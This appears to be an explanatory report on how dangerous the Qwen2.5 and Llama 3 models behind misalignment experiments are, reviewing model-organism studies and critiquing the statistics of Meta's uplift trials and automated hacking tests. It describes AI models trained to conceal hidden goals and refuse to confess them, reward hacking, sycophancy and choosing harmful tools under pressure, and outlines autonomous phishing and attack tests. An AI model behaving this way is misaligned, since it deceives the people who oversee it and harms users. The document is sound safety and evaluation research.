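# Dangerous-capability evidence for the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models used in misalignment experiments

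## Which open models misalignment experiments start from, and what a hazard test measures

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 are families of large language models released in 2024 by Alibaba and Meta, respectively. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers learned in training), run the models and train them further. Much stronger models have appeared since, but safety researchers still use these two families to study models that they have deliberately made behave badly.

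Each misalignment experiment produces model weights, and someone has to decide how to store them, whether to publish them and who may run them. Those decisions should depend on how much harm the model could do or help a person do. Large AI companies often test for this before releasing a model and publish their judgement. Models that researchers have deliberately misaligned usually get no such judgement, so the evidence has to come mostly from tests of the model they started from. Meta published a few hazard tests of Llama 3. Little or nothing comparable is known from Alibaba for Qwen2.5, and most of the other evidence comes from outside researchers.

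### Misaligned checkpoints and their starting models

A misaligned checkpoint is a saved set of model weights that researchers have deliberately trained to show misaligned behaviour, such as reckless advice, flattery or cheating on tests. Papers usually call it a model organism, a term from biology for a species that scientists study because it is easy to experiment on. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses the term for models engineered to show one specific failure. The starting model is the released model that researchers train to produce the misaligned checkpoint. Its developer has usually already instruction-tuned it, or trained it to follow requests and refuse some of them.

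The best-known experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) trained models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that did not involve code. The open-weight models it started from included Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of several sizes.

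Most of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. This takes little compute. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) needed only 397 training updates of 16 examples each to turn Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into a checkpoint that gives harmful medical advice.

Besides the low cost of training, researchers prefer open weights because many of the experiments need access to the inside of the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but without that access. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers GPT-4.1, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, alongside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Haseeb and Tahir needed the weights to replace the output of five attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) in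 each of their checkpoints with that of the starting model. In the checkpoint trained on risky financial advice, this reduced the share of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%.

One reason experiments use models from 2024 is comparability with earlier work. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct "the standard open-weight model organism" for emergent misalignment, and gives its use in earlier work as the reason for choosing it. Each new paper on the same model adds results for later papers to compare against, which strengthens the reason to use it again.

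Experiments on other kinds of misbehaviour also start from Llama models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 checkpoints from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct so that others could practise detecting hidden faults. Each checkpoint has one of 14 concealed behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained not to confess it. For half of the checkpoints, the example conversations came from a helpful-only Claude, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Africa and Mani, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained four failures into seven models, four of which were Llama 3.1 models. They did five training runs per failure for each smaller model and one for each 70B model, producing 108 checkpoints.

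Two more groups reuse the Qwen models and the earlier training data to question the original findings. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect can be predicted from the training data (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*), and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that it is robust (*An Emergent Mirage*).

| Work | Starting models from the two families | Parameters | Behaviour trained in | Weights released? |
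|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct; Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32 billion | Insecure code, with broad misalignment as a result | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues (2025) | Several, among them Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7 and 8 billion for the two named | Bad medical, financial and sports advice | Yes |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 14 hidden behaviours | Yes |
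| Africa and Mani | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, each with and without instruction tuning | 8 and 70 billion | Reward hacking, sycophancy, emergent misalignment, reliance on spurious cues | None found; code is public |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 14 and 32 billion | Insecure code; bad medical, financial and sports advice | Yes |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14 billion | Risky financial advice | None found |
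| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 billion | Bad medical, financial and sports advice | None found |

Experiments now use newer models alongside the older ones. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 3 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B, and Sheshadri and colleagues released variants of their checkpoints built on Qwen 3 14B.

The full names in the second column matter because the same training can affect variants of one model differently. Africa and Mani put their checkpoints through consistency training, which rewards a model when its answers agree with each other. This raised sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false answer) by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama 3.1 models without instruction tuning, compared with an average change of −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. A hazard score for "Llama 3" or "Qwen2.5", with no size or variant attached, is therefore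 weak evidence about any row of the table.

### What a misalignment rate measures

These experiments usually report the percentage of a checkpoint's answers that are misaligned. Researchers ask the checkpoint harmless questions, collect many answers, and have a second language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Rao and colleagues used eight questions with 50 answers to each, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Haseeb and Tahir required a coherence score of at least 70. On 168 prompts with eight answers each, their medical, financial and sports checkpoints gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

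On a separate set of nine prompts, the same three checkpoints reached 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. The rate therefore depends on the questions and the two cut-offs as well as the checkpoint. The grader also adds error. When Li and colleagues compared their grading model with human ratings of 200 answers, the rank correlation was 0.60, which is only moderate agreement.

The effect also depends on features of the training data that have nothing to do with morals, such as format and length. Li and colleagues changed only the format of their examples, for instance by rewriting advice as program code, and the misalignment rate dropped by 52.5% on average. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure a misaligned checkpoint, which then resisted a second round of bad training. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and once they evened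 out the lengths, they could misalign the cured model again.

Such checkpoints may also differ from a model that becomes misaligned without anyone intending it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow training leaves a strong trace in a model's internal activations, including in several of Turner and colleagues' checkpoints. An automated investigator with access to the trace was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, so it may be an artefact of how people build these models. The measured misbehaviour is still real, but the percentage is limited evidence about models that become misaligned unintentionally.

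A checkpoint with a high rate will not necessarily help with a crime. StrongREJECT tests how far a model complies with plainly harmful requests, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on it. Their checkpoints gave harmful answers to innocent questions but handled harmful questions much as before. Africa and Mani's checkpoints averaged 0.003 on StrongREJECT before consistency training and 0.113 after it. That increase reflects greater willingness to comply and does not establish whether the help would be any good.

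### Tendency and capability

All the scores so far describe what a model tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensity as a systematic tendency in behaviour, such as a bias or a set of values. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead measures whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Researchers already treat the two as separate objects of study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis from a conference of more than 100 participants, names both in the heading of one of its areas of risk assessment.

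*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's tendency to choose harmful actions separately from its capability to carry them out. The researchers gave models a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, either of which would complete it. The instructions warned against the harmful tool, the safe one kept returning errors, and they added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Since the tools were simulated, a model needed no real skill in hacking or biology to choose the harmful one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases under pressure. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent name but the same description and warnings.

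Across the models they tested, Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability was largely unrelated to this tendency. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of simulated crimes, similarly found that two Claude models carried out individual steps about equally well but differed widely in how much needless harm they did. These were commercial chat models, and the pattern may not hold for checkpoints trained to misbehave. Still, the results show that capability and this tendency need to be measured separately, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

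### How hazard tests work

The most direct hazard test measures uplift, which is how much better a person performs with a model than without it, usually with internet access in both cases. Policy writers make the same comparison for society and call it marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is possible with existing tools. Both are measured against a baseline, so a model that recites a dangerous fact adds little if a search engine returns the same fact.

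*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind at Amazon. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The trial produced 527 usable sets of results from people with a little relevant education, who wrote attack plans on paper and could not carry them out. One group had only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

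Any such trial needs a rule for when a difference is big enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" if the difference on at least one graded measure is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons, and is at least 10% of the measure's range (ten points on a scale from 0 to 100%). Both conditions must hold for plans written from scratch with the model and for plans revised with it. The 10% threshold is a convention, and a different developer could defend 5% or 20%.

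Under this rule, Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain, even though experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. Impressive output is therefore not enough to establish uplift. A null result, meaning no statistically significant effect, does not establish that uplift is zero either. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

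Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most evidence on open models comes from proxy benchmarks, which test knowledge or skill related to a hazard because researchers cannot test the hazard itself. The best known is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model with a high score has knowledge that would be useful to an attacker, but multiple-choice questions cannot test whether it could guide a beginner through months of practical work.

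Agent tasks come closer to action. The researchers put the model in an agent scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, and let it work towards a goal. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), for example, the model has to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of text. Scores often take the form pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

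pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a task in one of ten tries on average has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. Two papers can report very different numbers for the same model just because one reports pass@1 and the other pass@10, or because one used a better scaffold.

A developer verdict is a developer's published judgement, based on tests like these, of how hazardous its model is. After the radiological result in its trial, Amazon changed the model's training and content filter, tested again, and reached the verdict that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Meta based its verdicts on Llama 3 partly on trials with people. A verdict covers less when the model is downloadable, because the download doesn't include a content filter that runs on the company's servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can train them again.

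That retraining produced every checkpoint in the table, and misalignment researchers seldom follow it with a hazard test. Africa and Mani, for instance, tested theirs on general knowledge, graduate-level science, truthfulness and compliance with harmful requests, none of which measures how much harm a model could do. Researchers can therefore know that a checkpoint is misaligned without knowing how dangerous it is. Haseeb and Tahir's financial checkpoint misbehaves in about a third of its answers, but with 3 billion parameters it may be too weak to help anyone do serious damage. Sheshadri and colleagues' checkpoints behave normally on most inputs, but they have more than twenty times as many parameters and are free to download.

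## Meta's trials with people: did Llama 3 help attackers plan or hack?

Meta reported two trials with people in July 2024, when it released Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family. In one trial, Meta employees tried to break into practice computers. In the other, pairs of people wrote plans for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Neither trial found a statistically significant gain from using Llama 3. That result is more reassuring if the trials could have detected a small gain. Meta published enough to estimate the smallest detectable gain for the hacking trial, but not for the attack-planning trial.

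### The hacking trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes the hacking trial in detail, along with automated tests without human participants. Of 141 volunteers for the trial, 97 were eligible and 62 completed both parts. All 62 were full-time Meta employees. Half were experts, with experience such as breaking into systems professionally with the owner's permission, or a recognised hacking certificate. The other half counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and could already use a Linux command line.

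Each participant first had an hour to break into a practice machine using a search engine. After a break of five to ten minutes, they had another hour to break into a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model ran in a chat window without Meta's add-on safety filters. It was not connected to the hacking tools, so participants copied text back and forth. They did not know which model they were using, and the researchers gave them no guidance on how much to use it.

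Both machines came from Hack The Box, an online service for hacking practice, whose users rate them among its easiest. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to start with one machine and half with the other, so a difference in difficulty between the machines should not favour either hour.

The researchers divided each break-in into four phases: finding out what services the machine runs, identifying a weakness, using it to run commands, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead then checked the record of what each person had typed and discarded any phase that did not meet fixed criteria.

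Together, the novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. Novices who reached the same phase in both hours completed it 9 minutes and 12 seconds faster on average with the model. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model but were 1 minute and 44 seconds faster on comparable phases.

Wan and colleagues tested whether these differences could be due to chance with a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach some event (here, the end of a phase). The p-value was 0.34 for the novices and 0.75 for the experts. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Chance could therefore easily have produced the seven extra phases.

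The participants' own impressions were more favourable than the results. In a survey afterwards, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But people's views of how far the model had helped them reach their goals had almost no correlation with their actual speed-up (0.04). Users' reports that a model helped them are therefore poor evidence of uplift, at least over a single hour.

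Wan and colleagues call the uplift for both groups negligible in their main text. In the appendix, they are more careful and write that they cannot tell whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or some bias in the design. They also acknowledge that the trial could detect only large effects. The more careful conclusion is better supported, because a p-value of 0.34 does not show that an effect is negligible.

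The choice of participants also limits the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting hazard tests, warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many real attackers. It is unclear which way this would bias the trial, because a technically skilled novice may need the model less but may also get more out of it.

### The order of the two hours

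Every participant worked without the model first and with it second. The difference between the two hours therefore combines the effect of the model with everything else that changed in between:

observed change = effect of the model + effect of practice − effect of fatigue and time pressure.

Wan and colleagues list factors that could have helped or hurt participants in the second hour. Participants were already warmed up and may have used techniques they had learned in the first hour. But some sessions ran late and overlapped with scheduled meetings, and one participant lost time waiting for the model to finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. An outage also forced seven experts to do their second hour on a later day.

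The novices' seven extra phases are consistent with very different explanations. The model might have added all seven. It might have added none, with practice accounting for the whole gain, or it might have added twelve while fatigue and time pressure removed five. A larger trial with the same design would measure the total more precisely without separating its parts. (Swapping the machines doesn't help here, since it only balances their difficulty.)

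The usual remedy is to give half of the participants the model only in the first hour and the other half only in the second. Practice and fatigue then affect both conditions about equally, although people might still carry over something they learned from the model. Another is to use separate groups, as Gupta and colleagues did in Amazon's attack-planning trial.

### The chemical and biological trial

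Meta's other trial did use separate groups. Meta recruited people based on their scientific or operational experience and put them in teams of two. Teammates had the same skill level, either low (no formal training) or moderate (some formal training and practical experience). Each team had six hours to write a fictitious operational plan for a chemical or biological attack. The plan had to cover obtaining, producing, weaponizing and delivering the agent, as well as dealing with restricted materials, laboratory work and avoiding detection.

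The control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had either Llama 3 70B or Llama 3 405B, and Meta gave the models considerably more support than in the hacking trial. The models could search the web, read PDF files and run code. Meta had also loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers into a document retrieval system, which found relevant passages and passed them to the model.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans, rating each of the four stages of an attack on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. To reduce disagreement, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts usually see each other's ratings and revise their own. It then combined the stage ratings into one overall score for each plan.

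The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than the control teams. Meta found the same when it analyzed the 70B and 405B models separately, and when it separated the chemical scenarios from the biological ones. After checking the results with outside experts, Meta concluded there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

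Meta's published description is only a few paragraphs long. Meta mentions a preliminary study and a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a trial needs) and says that the sample was large enough. But it doesn't report the number of teams, the average scores, or the estimated difference between the groups and its uncertainty interval. It also doesn't say whether it assigned teams at random or whether the experts knew which plans came from teams with the model.

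Pooling the scores is reasonable because an average over many ratings is less noisy than any single rating, which makes a general improvement easier to detect. But if a model helps with just one stage, averaging in the other three dilutes the gain. In the chemical part of Amazon's trial, for example, Gupta and colleagues found that the model affected scientific quality and operational planning differently, which a single overall score would have obscured.

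### How a real effect can go undetected

The hacking trial provides enough numbers for an example. Without the model, the 31 novices completed 32 phases, or 1.03 each. With it, they completed 39, or 1.26 each, so the average change was 0.23 phases. Wan and colleagues do not report how much this change varied from person to person. Assume that it had a standard deviation of one phase, which is plausible when people complete about one phase on average. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average in a sample and the true average, is then

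1 / √31 ≈ 0.18 phases.

An average change is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.35 phases per person. This group completed seven extra phases, fewer than the roughly 11 needed for significance.

Suppose the model really increases the number of phases by 22%, and practice and fatigue cancel out. If Meta repeated the trial many times with new novices, the average changes would scatter around 0.23 with a standard error of 0.18. Only about 24% of them would reach 0.35, so the trial would miss a real effect of this size about three times out of four.

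A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and statisticians commonly aim for 80%. Meta would have needed about 154 novices, five times as many as it had, to reach 80% power for a gain of 22%. The table gives the power for several true effect sizes under the same assumptions.

| True gain in phases completed | Power with 31 novices | Power with 154 novices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 25% |
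| 22% | 24% | 80% |
| 35% | 52% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | over 99% |
| 100% | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are approximate, because the trial's log-rank test works differently and the true spread may be larger or smaller than one phase. But they agree with Wan and colleagues' statement that the trial could detect only large effects. A model that doubled the novices' progress would almost certainly have produced a significant result, but one that improved it by a fifth probably would not have.

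A confidence interval shows this better than a p-value because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the example, the 95% interval runs from a 12% loss to a 56% gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting effect sizes with such intervals and relying less on statistical significance.

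They also set a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. This protects against false alarms, which makes sense for a claim that an AI tool improves people's work. But it also makes real effects easier to miss, and in a hazard test, missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. At the 0.5% threshold, the example trial would detect a true gain of 22% only about 6% of the time.

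Researchers can show that uplift is small only if the whole interval lies below the smallest gain that would matter. Gupta and colleagues' 10% threshold is 0.4 phases on a four-phase range. The novices' average gain of 0.23 phases is below that, but the interval in the example extends to 0.58. On these assumptions, the hacking trial neither found material uplift nor ruled it out.

No such calculation is possible for the chemical and biological trial, though a standard formula shows what is missing. To compare two groups of equal size with 80% power at the 5% level, researchers need roughly

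*n* = 16 / *d*²

teams in each group, where *d* is the true difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A difference of 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large, requires 25 teams per group. A medium difference of 0.5 requires 64, and a small one of 0.2 requires 400. A power analysis could call any of these samples sufficient, depending on the difference that the researchers want to detect, and Meta doesn't say which difference it chose.

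Meta's separate results for each model and each kind of weapon are even harder to interpret. Each comparison uses only some of the teams, so it has less statistical power than the overall one unless Meta planned the sample around the subgroups. None of these comparisons showed a significant difference, but that adds little to the overall result.

Trials in this field are rarely large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies and found a median of 110 participants. If Meta's trial had been that size, with pairs split evenly between two groups, it would have had about 27 teams per group and could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. Gupta and colleagues compared 90 biological plans written without the model with 49 written with it from scratch. Even their study had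 80% power only for differences of about half a standard deviation or more, before correcting for testing many measures.

### The case for the trials

The trials still have strengths, most importantly that they measured people against an internet baseline. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that an early classroom exercise, in which students used chatbots to look into pandemic agents, had no such baseline. Measuring people also matters because, as Paskov and colleagues note, benchmarks alone poorly predict a model's effects in practice.

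Meta also tested people at more than one level of skill and, in the chemical and biological trial, gave the model the kind of tools a serious user would add. This makes the null result more informative than one from a chatbot without tools would be. The hacking trial is weaker in this respect because Meta left its hackers to work out for themselves how to use Llama 3, so they may have got less from it than a practised user would. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run uplift studies, and most thought participants should have training or experience with AI tools when a trial is meant to show the most a model can do.

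The trials also provide evidence against very large effects, which have been found with newer models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (the 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks) gave novices access to several of these models for up to 13 hours. On one test about human pathogens, they performed about four times as well as novices without the models. The tasks were different from Meta's, so the numbers are not comparable. But if Llama 3 405B had helped Meta's novices nearly that much, a trial with even 31 people would have detected it.

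Peppin and colleagues take a more reassuring view of null results from this period. They review trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic and conclude that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already allowed. Their table omits Meta's trial, whose result would have fitted this pattern. OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them with doctorates in biology, and also found no statistically significant uplift.

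Several null results are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on what each trial found. If four small trials all show a slight gain that isn't statistically significant, combining them may reveal a real effect. Anthropic described the uplift in its trial as "minor", and Gupta and colleagues summarise OpenAI's result as at most mild uplift. Peppin and colleagues note that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of the trials. A weakness in its methods could have affected several results.

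Their stronger argument is that planning is only one part of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so even a real improvement in planning might add little to the overall danger. This argument supports Meta's conclusion regardless of the trial's size. But it also means that a trial of written plans leaves out much of what could matter, such as whether a model can help someone find out why an experiment keeps failing. Many of the researchers McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that planning on paper was a good substitute for realistic attacks. Researchers at RAND were later less reassuring about the biological help that Llama 3.1 405B can give.

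Meta's finding of no significant uplift is therefore useful evidence, but outsiders can't easily check its "low risk" verdict. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, Reflection, is more explicit about the limits of its evidence. It describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. It states that the result was not statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Because the baseline was another AI model, the trial measured what Beam adds to the models people already have, whereas Meta measured what Llama 3 added to internet access.

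Meta could publish the number of teams in its trial and the confidence interval for the difference in their scores without helping an attacker. Outsiders could then see how large an effect the trial had ruled out. Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold other details of such trials, since a test scenario or a high-scoring plan could be dangerous.

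## Meta's automated hacking tests, and which Llama models its findings cover

Wan and colleagues also ran automated tests, in which Llama 3 worked without a human partner. In separate tests, it tried to deceive simulated victims, exploit flaws in very small programs, and carry out the stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Llama 3 was moderately persuasive and did well on the small programs, but it failed at every step of the attack that Meta rated as high-risk.

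These results mostly cover Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, and Meta made little effort to get the best performance out of either model. Misalignment researchers also use Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, for which Meta published far less.

### Simulated phishing

Spear-phishing means sending messages tailored to one person to trick them into, for example, installing malware or revealing company secrets. Wan and colleagues had a language model invent victims, each with a job, interests, a location and a cultural background. Another language model played the victim while the model under test tried to win the victim's trust and persuade them to do something unsafe. An automated judge scored 250 of these cases for each model.

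The test included Llama 3 70B and 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and Qwen 2 72B, from the generation before Qwen2.5. For Llama 3, Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

Four people also graded each model on the same ten cases without knowing which model it was. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53. The automated judge ranked GPT-4 Turbo first overall, followed by Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 405B and Mixtral. It also scored GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 72B significantly higher than Llama 3 405B at getting victims to do what the attacker wanted.

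The judge's scores correlated strongly with the human ones (0.89), although Wan and colleagues warn that the margin of error is wide with only four graders. A bigger problem is that the victims were language models, so the graders could judge whether a conversation looked persuasive, but nobody measured whether it would fool a real person.

Wan and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 is unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than the models already available. The evidence supports this, especially since the other models did not have their refusal training removed, so any refusals would have lowered their scores, and two of them still ranked above Llama 3. But this test compared Llama 3 only with other AI models, whereas Meta's trials with people compared it with internet search. If all five models made phishing much easier, this test would not show it.

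### The autonomous attack

In the attack test, the model controlled a Linux computer and had to attack a Windows server. The model wrote a command, software ran it and returned the output, and the model wrote the next command, for 100 rounds. Each run had its own isolated pair of machines, so runs could not affect each other.

The target was fairly easy. Wan and colleagues left the server close to its default settings but gave one user account an easily guessed password. They also gave the model a list of five leaked usernames and passwords, one of which worked on the server. The model could therefore have got in without finding a software flaw. The researchers also gave it some help by trying three similar sets of instructions and keeping the most successful one.

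Language models then checked the record of each run against more than 30 challenges modelled on the behaviour of real ransomware groups. The challenges included finding other computers on the network, creating an account to keep access, and encrypting files. Meta rated each challenge as low, moderate or high risk.

Llama 3 70B completed over half of the low-risk challenges. It could identify the services running on the server, for instance, but struggled to use that information to get in. Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo each completed several different moderate-risk challenges over multiple runs, and both moved data around the network. No model completed a high-risk challenge, and every attempt to run an exploit failed.

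The differences between models on the easier challenges are hard to interpret. Some models spent more time on ambitious steps and others on simple ones that were likely to work, so the success rates partly reflect strategy. The automated grading also credited models with some challenges they had not completed. These false positives would inflate the success rates, so they cannot explain the zero success rate on high-risk challenges. Missed successes could explain it, but Wan and colleagues don't report how often the grading missed one.

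### How much zero successes can rule out

Only 43 of the 85 test runs that Wan and colleagues report used Llama models. An appendix shows that they divided the runs among four models, although the passage giving the total is about Llama 3 and suggests that all 85 were Llama runs. The number of runs affects how high the true success rate could be.

Suppose that each run succeeds independently with probability *p*. The probability of seeing no success in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

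*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true rate were any higher, at least one success would have occurred more than 95% of the time. For 85 runs, the bound is 3.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.)

| Model | Runs | High-risk challenges completed | 95% upper bound on success per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 405B | 23 | 0 | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 0 | 12.7% |
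| Qwen 2 72B | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Both Llama models | 43 | 0 | 6.7% |
| All four models | 85 | 0 | 3.5% |

The 3.5% in the last row is a bound on the average success rate of the four models, weighted by their number of runs. For the 405B model alone, the data are compatible with a success rate of up to 12.2%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 73% chance of at least one success in ten runs, and anyone who has downloaded the model can easily run it ten times. The true rate may well be zero, but 23 runs are too few to show that it is close to zero. Meta would have needed 299 runs of a single model without a success to get that model's bound below 1%.

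These bounds also apply only to the setup that Meta tested. Every run used the same kind of target and the same simple agent, so more runs would have made the bounds more precise without showing how a better setup would perform. Wan and colleagues did not prompt the model to reason step by step or plan before acting. They also did not fine-tune it for the task, let it look up documents, or put it in a more elaborate agent scaffold. They acknowledge that an attacker who did these things might be more successful. The target ran Windows, so they have no data on Linux, macOS, cloud or mobile systems.

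Despite these limits, Wan and colleagues conclude that attackers are unlikely to succeed in using autonomous agents built on Llama 3. This is reasonable for the simple agent they tested. The models generally failed to get in even with a working password, which suggests that they were a long way from carrying out a whole attack. But the test is too limited to support the same conclusion about the best agent that someone could build from the weights. This matters because Meta can't stop people who download the weights from building better agents.

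### Exploiting small programs

The third test used small programming puzzles in the style of capture-the-flag tasks. In some, the model had to find text that satisfied conditions in a C, Python or JavaScript program. In others, it had to exploit a flaw in a database query or in the way a C++ program handled memory. Wan and colleagues gave the models no tools or worked examples.

Llama 3 405B scored highest among the models Wan and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral 8x22B and Google's Gemini Pro. They put its lead over GPT-4 Turbo at 22% in one place and 23% in another, without saying whether this is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. They consider the result incremental progress, not a breakthrough.

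Llama 3 405B did best of the models compared on these puzzles. That weakens an argument Meta could make about phishing, that releasing Llama 3 added little because better models were already available. For the puzzles, the case for low risk has to depend on how little any of the models could do. Wan and colleagues make that case, pointing out that the puzzles are tiny, that real programs did not fit into the amount of text a model could process at once, and that finding real flaws usually requires several rounds of feedback from analysis tools.

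That last point is also a reason the scores may understate what the model could do. Wan and colleagues cite a Google project that gave models such tools and improved results on an earlier version of the benchmark by up to 20 times. The project used other models, so the gain might differ for Llama 3. Still, a score from plain prompting is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

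Meta recommends that companies hosting Llama 3 add Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests and answers. In a test of requests for help with cyberattacks, the filter cut the violation rate by 50.4% for Llama 3 405B and 53.9% for the 70B model. Anyone running the weights can leave the filter out, so the results without it are the relevant ones for a misaligned checkpoint.

### Which Llama models Meta tested

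The next table shows which models Meta's findings cover. It includes the two trials with people as well as the automated tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber uplift (trial with people) | No | No | Yes | No result found |
| Chemical and biological uplift (trial with people) | No | Yes | Yes | No result found |
| Simulated phishing | No | Yes | Yes | No result found |
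| Autonomous attack | No | Yes, 20 runs | Yes, 23 runs | No result found |
| Exploiting small programs | Probably | Probably | Yes | No result found |

The table's entries for the 70B model are based on the assumption that Wan and colleagues mean Llama 3.1 throughout, and that the attack-planning trial also used Llama 3.1. They identify the model as Llama 3.1 in their account of the autonomous attack, but usually write just "Llama 3 70b", which was also the name of a model that Meta had released in April 2024. For the small programs, they mention instruction-tuned Llama 3 models in general and discuss only the 405B model's score.

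Meta tested the 405B model most thoroughly, but none of the misalignment experiments described earlier started from it, probably because it is expensive to train and run. Applying Meta's findings to these experiments therefore usually means inferring one model's capabilities from another's.

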